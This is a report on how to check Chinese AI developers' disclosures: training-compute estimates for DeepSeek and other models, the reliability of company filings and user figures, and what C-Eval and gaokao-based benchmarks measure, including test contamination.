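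DeepSeek's figures for parameters, tokens and hours are therefore consistent with one another. If it had claimed 300,000 hours, its chips would have had to run at about one and a half times their 8-bit maximum, which is impossible. But this check can't detect every false claim, because all three figures come from DeepSeek, which could in principle have understated both the tokens and the hours.

When a developer discloses its hardware but not its token count, an analyst can use the second calculation instead of the first, but has to assume a utilisation rate. If the analyst assumes 30% and the true rate was 45%, the estimate will be a third too low.

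The formula also leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text, and V4's training included passages of up to a million tokens. It doesn't count failed stretches of training either. When V4's error rate suddenly jumped, DeepSeek's remedy included going back a short way and retraining.

Post-training is the largest omission from the estimates in the table. For V3 this stage took about 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 0.2%, so leaving it out made almost no difference. In its late-2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek put post-training at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. For V4 it first trained more than ten specialist models, for subjects such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. The calculation 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion includes none of that work, so the estimates are probably too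 low for 2026 models. The reports don't give enough information to work out by how much.

The training compute of a model built on an older one also includes the older one's compute. Epoch's table listed DeepSeek's V3.1 at 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP but left V3.2, which was built on it, blank. Z.ai mentions in its GLM-5 report that DeepSeek used another 943.7 billion tokens to adapt V3.2 to a form of attention that needs less compute. Those tokens add about 0.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so a reasonable entry for V3.2 would have been 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, excluding post-training.

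### Confidence labels and closed models

Epoch AI takes training compute directly from publications where it can. Otherwise it estimates the figure from the model's design and training data, or from the hardware and the length of the training. It then labels the record "Confident" if the figure is accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" if within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" if within a factor of 30.

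Epoch labels its estimate for DeepSeek-V3 "Confident", so the range runs from about 1.1 × 10^24 to 1.0 × 10^25. Its estimate for Qwen3-Max, a closed model that Alibaba released in September 2025, is 1.5 × 10^25 and is labeled "Speculative". The range for Qwen3-Max runs from 5 × 10^23 to 4.5 × 10^26, a factor of 900. The central estimates suggest that Alibaba used more than four times as much compute as DeepSeek, but the ranges overlap, so the table alone doesn't establish that it used more.

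A chart that plots both models as identical dots hides this difference. The uncertainty is greatest for some of the largest models, because Alibaba published much less about its bigger closed model than about the open Qwen3-235B. Any trend line for the most compute used by a Chinese developer therefore depends heavily on a few speculative points.

The labels also involve some judgement. Epoch labels its figure for Qwen3-235B only "Likely", even though it is exactly what the formula gives for 22 billion active parameters and 36 trillion tokens. It labels its figure for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, "Confident". That figure is 4.0 × 10^24, which is 18% above V3, while the GPU-hours that DeepSeek later reported for R1 suggest an increase closer to 5%. The two estimates are still well within a factor of 3 of each other.

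*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tries to estimate a closed model's size from the number of obscure facts it can recall, since a model needs parameters to store them. Four of the Kimi models in the study are known to have a trillion parameters each, which makes them a good test of the method. Their estimates ranged from 682 billion for Kimi K2 to 1.4 trillion for Kimi K2.5, which is accurate enough to tell a trillion-parameter model from one with 100 billion. The method doesn't solve the problem of estimating training compute, because it estimates total parameters while the formula uses active ones, and the token count remains unknown.

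### The scores

Developers choose the tests and run many of them, but the results are still more informative than the summaries. In the V4 report, DeepSeek says V4-Pro's base model (the version before post-training) has "near-universal dominance" over V3.2's. The accompanying table shows V3.2's base model ahead on BigCodeBench, a programming test, by 63.9 to 59.2, and on a Chinese mathematics test by 92.6 to 90.9.

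Some reports also acknowledge where a model trails its competitors. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was about three to six months behind the best US models in reasoning, although US government tests have been less favourable to DeepSeek's models than the company's own tests. ByteDance conceded "considerable gaps" with Anthropic's Claude in coding and clear gaps with Google's Gemini in knowledge of obscure facts. Readers can independently look up the GLM-5 report's results from Arena and Artificial Analysis, but not those from CC-Bench-V2, Z.ai's internal test suite.

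The details of a test can matter as much as the score. When ByteDance compared Seed2.0 with rivals on agent tasks, it gave each model the higher of its official score and its score in ByteDance's own test, which is fair to competitors. But ByteDance also hired experts to remove unclear questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, and used that version, so the scores aren't comparable with scores on the original.

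The broadest claims in these reports deserve the least weight. In the introduction to its V4.1-Flash report, DeepSeek states that the model can complete over 95% of real-world tasks. There is no complete list of such tasks from which to calculate that percentage, and DeepSeek acknowledges in the same introduction that the model trails larger ones on scientific work. ByteDance describes Seed2.0's prices as roughly a tenth of those of frontier models, but its own price table only partly supports this. Seed2.0 Pro cost about a tenth as much as Claude Opus 4.5, but between a quarter and a sixth as much as GPT-5.2.

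### What DeepSeek's cost figures cover

The best-known number from any Chinese technical report is the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of training V3. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour to get $5.576 million. The figure covers pre-training, an extension to longer texts and post-training, but only for the final, successful run.

DeepSeek wrote in the same report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. The 2,048 H800s in the cluster used to train V3 would have cost about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each, or eleven times the quoted sum. The rental method is legitimate, since a company can use the same chips for other projects afterwards, but it measures only the cost of repeating the run with everything already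 worked out.

Few people paid attention to the $5.6 million figure when it appeared in December 2024. A month later DeepSeek released R1, its chatbot became hugely popular, and on 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. By then many commentators were presenting the figure as the cost of R1, or even of building a company like DeepSeek, and comparing it with US companies' entire budgets. But it covered only the final training run of an earlier model. The proper comparison is with the cost of one American model's final training run, which US companies rarely publish.

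The efficiency was real enough. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) summarises the technical explanations as R1's architecture, its heavy use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for good answers) and clever engineering under US export controls. V3's figures support the architectural explanation, since the model used only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token.

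DeepSeek published a cost for R1 only in September 2025, when a revised version of the R1 paper appeared in the journal Nature. The total was $294,000, again at $2 per GPU-hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

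These hours are consistent with the other details in the paper. DeepSeek used 512 chips for about 198 hours on R1-Zero, or about 101,000 GPU-hours, and for about 80 hours on R1, or about 41,000 GPU-hours.

Some headlines then said that R1 had cost less than $300,000 to train, which was misleading in a different way because the figure covers only turning an existing model into a reasoning model. Starting from scratch would also require training V3's base model, which brings the total to about $5.9 million, still without the research. The $294,000 also excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model, for which DeepSeek disclosed that it had used Nvidia's older A100 chips.

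Peer review was new for a model this prominent. Eight referees examined the paper, and Nature published their comments with DeepSeek's replies. In response, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human and added information about its training data and safety. Addressing the suspicion that it had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately but acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data contained text written by other AI models.

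Peer review makes the R1 paper a better source on how the method works than an ordinary technical report, but it lends less support to the cost figure. Referees judge whether the methods and conclusions make sense, and they don't normally inspect a company's computing logs or electricity bills. The GPU-hours therefore still come from DeepSeek's own account, which is detailed and plausible.

### Is disclosure shrinking?

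AI companies across the industry are probably disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment that scores AI companies out of 100, found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from newly added companies and new questions about data acquisition, usage and monitoring. The index first included Alibaba and DeepSeek in 2025, so it can't show whether either company became more secretive.

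As a group, developers of open models scored above the average. But the index covers much more than technical reports, so a company could describe its architecture in detail and still score badly because it said little about where its data came from.

The developers' own documents are better evidence of a trend, but that evidence is mixed. DeepSeek still publishes parameter and token counts for its open models and describes their architecture in as much detail as ever. But the pre-training section of the V4 report gives neither GPU-hours nor a cost, the two numbers that made the V3 report famous. One guess is that DeepSeek concluded the earlier figures brought it too much trouble. Another is that it wants to be discreet about its chips, as export controls give any Chinese developer a reason to be.

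Moonshot AI disclosed details of K3 in stages. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised to release the weights by 27 July and to explain the architecture and training in a later report. The explainer *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works* noted that the company had not yet disclosed the active parameter count, training data or training methods. The report has since come out, and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, cites its figure of 104.2 billion active parameters, more than twice V4-Pro's. A tracker entry completed at launch and never updated would lack this figure.

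K3's active parameter count only partly narrows the range for its training compute. Each trillion training tokens adds about 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the total would be 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP if Moonshot used as many tokens as for K2, and 2.1 × 10^25 if it used as many as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro. Moonshot also said that K3's training improved the model about 2.5 times as much per unit of compute as its predecessor's training did. If so, even an exact FLOP count would be a poor guide to how much better K3 is than K2.

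When Tencent announced the Hy3 preview in April 2026, it disclosed the model's parameter counts and said it had rebuilt its training infrastructure since February (Tencent, 2026). ByteDance's and Alibaba's closed models are a bigger problem for trackers because the companies' incentives have changed. A developer that releases its weights gains little by hiding a parameter count that anyone can check, but one that sells access can keep the count private. If more flagship models stay closed, as Qwen4-Max has, more of Epoch's entries for China will probably look like its entry for Qwen3-Max.

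Hardware hours are already almost impossible to find. Outsiders can at best estimate them for DeepSeek's V4-Pro by scaling up from V3. V4-Pro needed about three times as much compute for pre-training, so at V3's efficiency it would have taken roughly 7.9 million H800-hours, or about $16 million at $2 an hour. If DeepSeek used newer Nvidia chips or Huawei chips for part of the training, the real number of hours could be quite different.

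## How far can company announcements and stock-exchange filings be trusted?

When a developer publishes no technical report, outsiders have to rely on what it tells customers, journalists and investors. A company may describe the same model in a WeChat post, at a launch event and in its half-year results, but it risks far more by misleading investors than by exaggerating on stage.

### Who pays for a false statement

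The list runs roughly from the heaviest penalty to the lightest.

1. Prospectuses and financial results. Company directors answer for these personally. In 直真科技's *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), the half-year report of a software company listed in Shenzhen, the directors and senior managers guarantee that there are no false records or major omissions and accept individual and joint legal liability. Z.ai and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong, where knowingly or recklessly publishing false information that is likely to move a share price is a crime, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison.
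2. Results calls. Managers speak to investors under much the same law, but they protect themselves with disclaimers about anything that lies in the future.
3. Business media, such as Yicai (the English name of 第一财经), Caixin and 36Kr. An outlet risks its reputation, and its report is only as good as the document or person behind it.
4. Launch events, company websites and companies' own WeChat posts. A flattering comparison rarely costs a company more than some embarrassment.
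5. Government press offices. They often repeat what local companies tell them, and a city that wants to look strong in AI has little reason to check.

Promotional government news ranks last, but a regulator's notices about its own decisions, such as the CAC's lists, do not. Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) places the model among the world's top open-source models in "international comprehensive tests" without naming the tests. Press offices sometimes publish details that are hard to find elsewhere. In January 2026, Beijing Municipal Government disclosed that 109 of the city's 201 filed models were fine-tuned versions of models already on the list, a detail missing from the CAC's public entries.

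The penalty also doesn't make every sentence of a filing equally reliable. Hong Kong's stock exchange disclaims all responsibility for the contents, and auditors check the annual accounts but usually not the half-year ones. Much of the text around the accounts is advertising. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) cites a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and puts it above the scores of two leading American models. Later in the document, the company acknowledges that "benchmark scores are reported by us". The filing's chart of progress from GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.3 deserves more trust, because its scores come from Artificial Analysis.

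Z.ai also has a lot to gain from making a good impression. It sold its shares at HK$116.20 in January 2026. They reached HK$2,980 in June and stood at HK$1,195 on the day of the half-year results, according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026).

### What the accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax disclose

The two companies listed on 8 and 9 January 2026. Z.ai is easy to miss in a search because it published its previous results as Knowledge Atlas Technology, in *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, and Chinese media call it 智谱 (Zhipu). Its stock code, 2513, has stayed the same. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) is in US dollars, while Z.ai's accounts are in yuan (about 6.7 to the dollar). The figure for MiniMax's 2025 research spending comes from Jiemian's *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO*.

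| Company and period | Revenue | Research and development | Pay of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, 2025 | 724 million yuan | 3,180 million yuan | 1,363 million yuan |
| Z.ai, first half of 2026 | 954 million yuan | 2,131 million yuan | – |
| MiniMax, 2025 | $79 million | $253 million | – |
| MiniMax, first half of 2026 | $117 million | $297 million | $69 million |

Z.ai and MiniMax each spent more than twice their revenue on research in the first half of 2026. MiniMax spent $297 million, more than in all of 2025, and attributes the increase mainly to cloud services for training. Even if all its employees worked in research, at least $228 million of that went on something other than pay. The same calculation for Z.ai in 2025 gives at least 1.8 billion yuan. Most of this non-pay spending presumably went on computing at both companies, though some went on data and other services.

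Revenue is a decent measure of demand. Z.ai's income from its cloud platform, where customers pay to use its models over the internet, rose from 29 million to 825 million yuan in a year. MiniMax earned 61% of its revenue outside mainland China, where the CAC registry does not apply.

When Z.ai reported its results, managers told investors that annualised revenue had reached $1.6 billion, and Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) put the figure in its headline next to the half-year revenue. Huxiu explains that Z.ai had multiplied its August revenue by twelve. August alone therefore brought in about $130 million, nearly as much as the whole first half. That is extraordinary growth if it lasts, but recording $1.6 billion in a database as a year's revenue would be a mistake.

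### From spending to computing power

Capital expenditure is a badly misleading guide to Z.ai's computing power. This spending fell by 84% in 2025, from 462 million to 75 million yuan, though the company hadn't cut back on computing. Z.ai had mostly stopped leasing equipment, which counts as capital expenditure, and started buying computing as a service, which doesn't.

Computing fees are a better guide. In a research note for the brokerage GF Securities, 王 puts Z.ai's computing fees at 20 million yuan in 2022 and 1.15 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, when they made up 72% of the company's research spending.

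The fees for 2026 can be estimated from Z.ai's "compute multiplier", the cloud revenue it earns per yuan spent on computing for training and inference (running finished models for users). Z.ai says this ratio rose about 14-fold in a year. Cloud revenue rose to 28 times its earlier level, so spending on computing must have roughly doubled, to between 2.2 and 2.4 billion yuan. Judging by its profit margin, Z.ai spent about 620 million yuan serving cloud customers. If all of that was computing, 1.6 to 1.8 billion yuan remains for research, an increase of 40–55%. This fits the accounts well, since total research spending grew by 536 million yuan. However, the multiplier is Z.ai's own measure, and no accounting standard defines it.

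A budget of 1.7 billion yuan is about $250 million. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, it would buy about 125 million hours, or 45 times what V3 needed. GLM-5 took roughly twice V3's training compute by the usual rule of thumb, so its main training would have used less than 5% of those hours. Z.ai may also have done part of that training in 2025. It could have spent the rest of the budget on other models, reinforcement learning, failed runs and experiments, or it may have paid much more than $2 per GPU-hour.

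Trackers can use a company's accounts to set a rough upper limit on its total training and to tell whether spending is rising. They can't work out a particular model's training compute, because the accounts don't include the price per hour of compute or how the company divided the hours between projects. Z.ai mentions a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips, but only in connection with inference.

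Occasionally a filing gives a model's specifications directly. Z.ai's half-year results list GLM-5.3-Flash at 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active, with training data on a "30T" scale. If that means 30 trillion tokens, training compute was about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × active parameters × tokens). The same document states that GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and size as GLM-5.2 and differs only in post-training. Database maintainers would otherwise have to guess whether the new version number meant a new base model.

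### "No.1 in China"

On 12 January 2026 SenseTime (2026), an AI company best known for image recognition, announced that its SenseNova V6.5 model had "Ranked No.1 in China in 2025". SenseNova V6.5 Pro did rank first among Chinese models on the Chinese leaderboard SuperCLUE, with 75.35 points, ahead of ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

The headline leaves out that SuperCLUE was ranking models on answering questions about images. The result therefore has little bearing on how well SenseNova writes code or reasons about text. It also comes from the December edition, and one month's ranking can't establish who led throughout 2025.

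The phrase "in China" excludes foreign models, and SenseTime's text gives no overall score for any of them. It does describe Chinese models as "narrowing the gap" with international leaders, which implies that a gap remained. It also omits the runner-up's score, so readers can't tell whether SenseNova won clearly or narrowly. SenseNova led the Chinese models in seven of the 20 sub-tasks, including text recognition and scientific reasoning, and other Chinese models presumably led in most of the rest.

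The body of SenseTime's announcement names the list and the month and specifies that the comparison is with Chinese models, so a careful reader can correct the headline. Those details are lost when somebody copies only the headline. A tracker should record the result as "first among Chinese models, SuperCLUE vision-language list, December 2025", with the score.

Listing documents also narrow the group of companies being compared. Zhitongcaijing's *IPO News* (2025) introduced Z.ai as China's largest independent model maker. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan had ranked it first by 2024 revenue among independent developers, a category that excludes companies with older businesses. Among all developers, it ranked second with a market share of 6.6%. That share probably covers only spending by institutional customers, because Z.ai's revenue was 6.6% of that spending and 5.9% of the whole Chinese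 market.

### 1.439 billion users

In its January post, the Beijing government also credited the city's leading models with 1.439 billion registered users, more than the population of China. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which has surveyed internet use since 1997, put the number of generative AI users nationwide at 602 million in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population, in its *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026).

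Both figures can be right. The registered-user total is a count of accounts, so a student who has signed up for Doubao, Kimi and ERNIE is counted three times, and normally still is after giving up all three. The total may also include foreign customers. CNNIC estimates how many people used a generative AI product at least once in the previous six months, so its December figure includes people who asked a chatbot a single question in August.

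Active users are people or accounts that used a product within a shorter period, usually a month. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) reports that Doubao had more than 382 million monthly active users in the first half of 2026. This is the most useful of the three measures for comparing products, but adding up several products' active users again double-counts people who use more than one.

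Dividing Beijing's figure by CNNIC's gives 2.4 accounts per user, but this isn't an average, because Beijing's figure covers only the city's leading models while CNNIC's covers the whole country.

CNNIC's figure includes some very light use. According to QuestMobile, an analytics firm cited in CNNIC's report, people spent an average of 143 minutes a month in AI companies' own apps but less than six minutes with the assistants built into their phones. CNNIC can repeat the same question, which helps it track growth. The share of the population using generative AI rose from 17.7% in December 2024 to 36.5% in June 2025 and 42.8% in December 2025, so growth was much faster in the first half of 2025 than in the second.

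Companies tend to prefer cumulative totals. MiniMax's products had attracted about 236 million users by the end of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax's Stock Jumps After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles*. Its consumer products earned $53 million that year, or about 22 cents per user, so most of the 236 million probably paid nothing or had already left. Z.ai reported that its paying daily users had increased by 603% since the start of 2026 but gave no starting number, so the percentage is nearly useless.

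### Delays, slips and corrections

Companies commit least firmly to what they say about future models. MiniMax opened the call on its 2025 results by warning that it had no obligation to update forward-looking statements unless the law required it. Investors can't assume that a launch date still stands just because the company hasn't withdrawn it.

ByteDance's late launch of Seedance 2.5 is a mild example. The date on the launch post corrected the record, but the headline of a June news report still gives the promised date. A database that relied on that report would be off by several weeks, so it is safer to leave the release date blank until the launch.

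News reports can also introduce errors that the company never made. Z.ai's half-year results produced several:

- In the Reuters report, Mo and Baptista, in *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*, gave the rise in research spending as 36.6%. The filing has 33.6%, and its own totals confirm that figure.
- At DoNews, 杨 (2026), in *智谱 2026 年上半年归母亏损 20.71 亿元，同比亏损收窄 12.1%*, wrote that the platform had more than 7.4 million users at the end of June. The filing gives 5.8 million for that date and 7.4 million for the day of the announcement, two months later.

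An English version of Zhitongcaijing's earlier article on the prospectus made a much larger mistake, giving Z.ai's 2024 research spending as 2,195 billion yuan instead of 2,195 million. But Yicai's quick report, *智谱：上半年收入9.54亿元，同比增长399.7%* (2026), gave the main half-year figures correctly on the evening they came out.

Accurate reports can leave opposite impressions. 杨's headline said that Z.ai's loss had narrowed by 12.1%, while Huxiu stressed that it had widened. The Bamboo Works' *Direct Drive does AI* reported that the net loss had shrunk by 12.1%, while the adjusted loss, which excludes items such as share-based pay and changes in the book value of investors' shares, had grown by 12.1%. The adjusted figure is better for tracking AI development because it is closer to what the company spent on running the business and building models.

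## What do C-Eval and other Chinese exam benchmarks measure?

In the spring of 2023, Chinese researchers began turning school, university and professional exams into benchmarks for language models. The best known is C-Eval. Huang, Bai and colleagues argued in *C-Eval* that a model for Chinese users needs testing on Chinese culture, history and law, and that even a flawless translation of an English benchmark would leave these out.

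### The questions and the scoring

C-Eval has 13,948 questions in 52 subjects. Each question has four options and one right answer.

| Level | Subjects | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle school | 7 | 1,409 | History, physics |
| High school | 8 | 1,594 | Chinese, chemistry |
| College | 25 | 6,249 | Economics, law, veterinary medicine |
| Professional | 12 | 4,696 | Physician, tax accountant, civil servant |

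One high-school chemistry question describes mixing a strong acid of pH 2 with a strong alkali of pH 13 to get a liquid of pH 11. The model has to pick the ratio of acid to alkali by volume from 11:1, 9:1, 1:11 and 1:9. The answer is 9:1, and finding it takes a short calculation as well as the definition of pH. Eight of the most demanding subjects, all in mathematics, physics and chemistry, also form a separate benchmark called C-Eval Hard.

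Most of the questions come from mock exams that anyone can download. Huang and colleagues avoided the official national exams because those are so widely available online that models have probably trained on them. They also preferred PDF and Word files to web pages, and licensed about 2,000 questions from a website that charges for them.

As a further precaution, C-Eval published the answers to only 1,606 questions. Of these, 260 are worked examples and 1,346 form a validation set that developers can use while adjusting a model. The other 12,342 form the test set. A developer downloads them, runs the model and uploads its answers, and the C-Eval website returns the accuracy. The overall score is the average over the 52 subjects, so each subject counts equally however many questions it has.

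A model that picks options at random will get about 25%. To correct for this, suppose that a model knows the answer to some share of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. That share is then:

(accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

C-Eval reports plain accuracy. The table adds corrected figures for some of the models that Huang and colleagues tested at launch. The models were given no worked examples in those tests.

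| Model | C-Eval | Corrected | C-Eval Hard | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 66.4% | 55% | 53.3% | 38% |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 51.0% | 35% | 36.7% | 16% |
| GLM-130B (Tsinghua University) | 44.0% | 25% | 30.7% | 8% |
| MOSS (Fudan University) | 33.1% | 11% | 28.4% | 5% |

Correcting for guessing never changes the order of the models, but it makes low scores easier to interpret. MOSS answered about a third of the questions correctly, but could answer only about a tenth without guessing. Even the corrected scores are somewhat too high, because a model that can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time.

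### What a translated test would miss

The chemistry question would work equally well in another language, and so would much of the rest of C-Eval. Science, technology and mathematics account for 20 of the 52 subjects and therefore 38% of the score. The distinctively Chinese subjects include the bar exam, tax accounting, the tour-guide licence, Chinese literature, modern Chinese history, and Marxism and Mao Zedong Thought. In the last two, the correct answers are those taught in the official syllabus. A high score on those two subjects is evidence that a model knows the doctrine, which is useful to a developer who needs CAC approval for a chatbot.

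The launch results suggest that local knowledge and reasoning are fairly separate. GLM-130B trailed ChatGPT by only 1.1 points in the humanities but by 12.3 points in science and mathematics. Training on extra Chinese text doesn't always raise scores. *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024) describes adapting Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, to Chinese. The adapted base model scored 49.1% on C-Eval's test set, slightly below the original's 50.3%. C-Eval therefore mostly tests what a model knows and can work out, and only secondarily its command of Chinese.

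Law is probably the field where a translated test would be least useful. Zeng (2023), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Chinese Understanding*, tested models on Chinese exams in medicine, law, psychology and education. The best accuracy in law was 23.9%, no more than random guessing would earn on C-Eval, while GPT-3.5 reached 69.3% in clinical medicine. The law questions may have been harder, but anatomy is also the same in every country, while a model trained mostly on American legal texts would not have learned the law that a Chinese bar exam tests.

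CMMLU, another multiple-choice set from 2023, has about 11,500 questions on 67 topics. It covers more everyday knowledge than C-Eval, including Chinese food culture and driving rules, which seldom appear in standard academic exams. The two tests overlap in most other respects, so high scores on both are weaker evidence than high scores on two unrelated tests.

### Tests based on the gaokao

The gaokao, the national university entrance exam held every June, also requires written answers. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced GAOKAO-Bench, a set of 2,811 questions from the exams of 2010 to 2022. A program marked answers to the 1,781 objective questions, and two teachers marked each answer to the other 1,030, which included essays and multi-step problems. Zhang and colleagues then converted the results to the exam's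 750-point scale.

The better version of GPT-4 scored 447 in the sciences and 485 in the humanities, against 333 and 397 for Baidu's ERNIE-Bot. Results varied widely by subject. On the objective questions, ERNIE-Bot beat GPT-4 in politics by 87% to 76% and in chemistry by 66% to 44%, but scored 31% in English to GPT-4's 93%. A ranking based on total scores therefore depends on the mix of subjects, while a developer could use the subject scores to decide what to work on.

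GAOKAO-Bench consists of the famous questions that C-Eval avoids. As a check, Zhang and colleagues gave six models the objective questions from the 2023 exam, and all six did worse than on the older questions. The two GPT-4 versions lost 0.6 and 2.4 points, two Baichuan models lost 2.6 each, and two small ChatGLM models lost 5.8 and 6.7. Zhang and colleagues attributed the drops to normal variation in difficulty. That could explain why all six did worse, but it doesn't explain well why the ChatGLM models lost so much more than GPT-4.

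*GAOKAO-Eval* (Lei, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used the 2024 exam as a held-out test by choosing open models released before 6 June. Fifty-four experienced gaokao examiners marked the written answers without being told that a machine had produced them.

The models' scores barely depended on how difficult the questions were. Lei and colleagues compared the results with the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

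P(correct) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

Here θ is the candidate's ability and b is the difficulty of the question, so the chance of success should fall steadily as questions get harder. The curve fitted the language models so badly that predicting the same average score for every question would have worked better (R² was −0.23). A teacher can safely assume that a human candidate who solves the last problem on a mathematics paper found the first one easy, but the same inference was unsafe for these models. They predate the first reasoning models, and Lei and colleagues found signs that OpenAI's o1 reduced the mismatch.

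### From 66% to 93%

GPT-4 led C-Eval's public leaderboard for about six weeks. On 25 June 2023 ChatGLM2, from Tsinghua and the company now called Z.ai, took first place with 71.1% against GPT-4's 68.7%. ChatGLM2's lead came from the humanities and social sciences. GPT-4 was still ahead in science and mathematics, and it scored 54.9% on C-Eval Hard against ChatGLM2's 50%.

The C-Eval team gave readers several warnings about this leaderboard. It used an asterisk to mark the models it had tested itself, such as GPT-4. The other results, including ChatGLM2's, came from users' submissions. Some models had seen five worked examples before each question and others none. These examples raised GPT-4's score by 2.3 points but lowered GLM-130B's by 3.7. Submitters could also keep a result private, so a company could publish only flattering ones. The team's stated aim, repeated in the C-Eval code repository,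 was to help developers find their models' strengths and weaknesses. Huang and colleagues also acknowledged that accuracy on exam questions doesn't measure tool use, safety, bias or robustness.

The latest scores are much higher. In LLM Stats' *C-Eval*, a ranking of 17 models, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus leads with 93.3%, followed by Qwen3.5-397B with 93.0% and the base version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 with 92.5%. LLM Reference's *C-Eval* covers 19 models and puts DeepSeek's R1-Zero first with 92.8%, a figure from DeepSeek's own paper. Neither list is complete, since the first omits R1-Zero's score and the second omits the two higher Qwen scores.

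C-Eval is saturated, meaning the leading models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer rank them. Qwen3.6 Plus, a 2026 model, scores only half a point higher than R1-Zero, from January 2025, although Chinese models improved enormously in between. The 0.8-point gap between Qwen3.6 Plus and K2 would amount to 11 questions on the validation set, where the margin of error for a score of 93% is about 1.4 points either way. On the much larger test set, the margin is still about 0.5 points. Part of the missing 7% is presumably due to ambiguous questions and mistakes in the answer key, which a more capable model could not overcome.

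It also matters whether a score comes from the validation set or the test set. *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* gives results on both for six models, each tested with and without worked examples. All 12 validation scores were higher than the corresponding test scores, by 1 to 5 points. The validation questions may just be a little easier, but comparing one model's validation score with another's test score could still show a lead that doesn't exist.

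### Why hiding the answers was not enough

Withholding the answer key protects a benchmark only if the answers aren't available elsewhere. *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023) searched the web for C-Eval's 1,346 validation questions and checked whether the pages it found were in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that many developers train on. It found 616 of the questions (45.8%) there, 547 of them with the right answer. For MMLU, the best-known English exam benchmark, the share of questions found there was 29.1%.

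Li and colleagues then compared models' accuracy on questions absent from the archive with their accuracy on questions that appeared there with answers.

| Model | Not found | Found with answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 67.2% | 81.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.2% | 62.9% | +6.7 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 55.1% | 58.9% | +3.8 |
| Llama-2 7B | 31.4% | 33.6% | +2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.2% | 46.1% | −1.1 |

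The three Chinese models gained the most on the leaked questions, while the two trained mainly on English gained little or nothing. This suggests that the Chinese models remembered the questions, since all five models should have done clearly better if the questions were just easier. The leaked questions raised Yi 6B's overall score by about six points. The method can't prove that a particular model saw a particular page, because few developers publish their training data. It also misses exam papers that developers bought or collected privately, so the true share of leaked questions could be higher.

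Nobody outside the C-Eval team can run the same search on the test set, because the search requires the correct answers. But Huang and colleagues split each subject's questions randomly between the validation and test sets, so close to half of the test questions were probably online too, most of them with their answers. Withholding the answer key couldn't prevent this, because the mock exams were public before C-Eval existed.

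A developer who wants a better score could also have staff or a stronger model answer the test questions, which are public, and add the results to the training data. The C-Eval website accepts up to five submissions a day and returns a score for every subject, so a developer can see which subjects need more practice. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models on Discipline Knowledge Acquisition* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) considers both accidental overlap and deliberate use of released benchmarks as possible explanations for Chinese models' high scores on such tests.

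Training a model on similar exams can also raise its C-Eval score, even if no test questions have leaked. Lei and colleagues trained a model called WQX on gaokao questions, and its scores rose on both C-Eval and CMMLU. They took this as a sign that gaokao material teaches broad skills. That may be partly right, since WQX also improved on a set of mathematics problems in English. But students who drill for one exam usually get better at others in the same format, and a C-Eval score can't show how much of a model's gain comes from broad skills and how much from practice with the format.

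### Successors and remaining uses

Newer tests are meant to fix particular faults. Chinese SimpleQA has 3,000 short factual questions with no answer options, so a model can't score 25% by guessing. SuperGPQA, from 2025, has graduate-level questions in 285 disciplines, with up to ten options each. It is harder than C-Eval, but it is in English and doesn't replace C-Eval's questions on Chinese law and history. *C2LEVA*, by Li, Wong and colleagues, has 22 tasks in Chinese and English, with safeguards against contamination.

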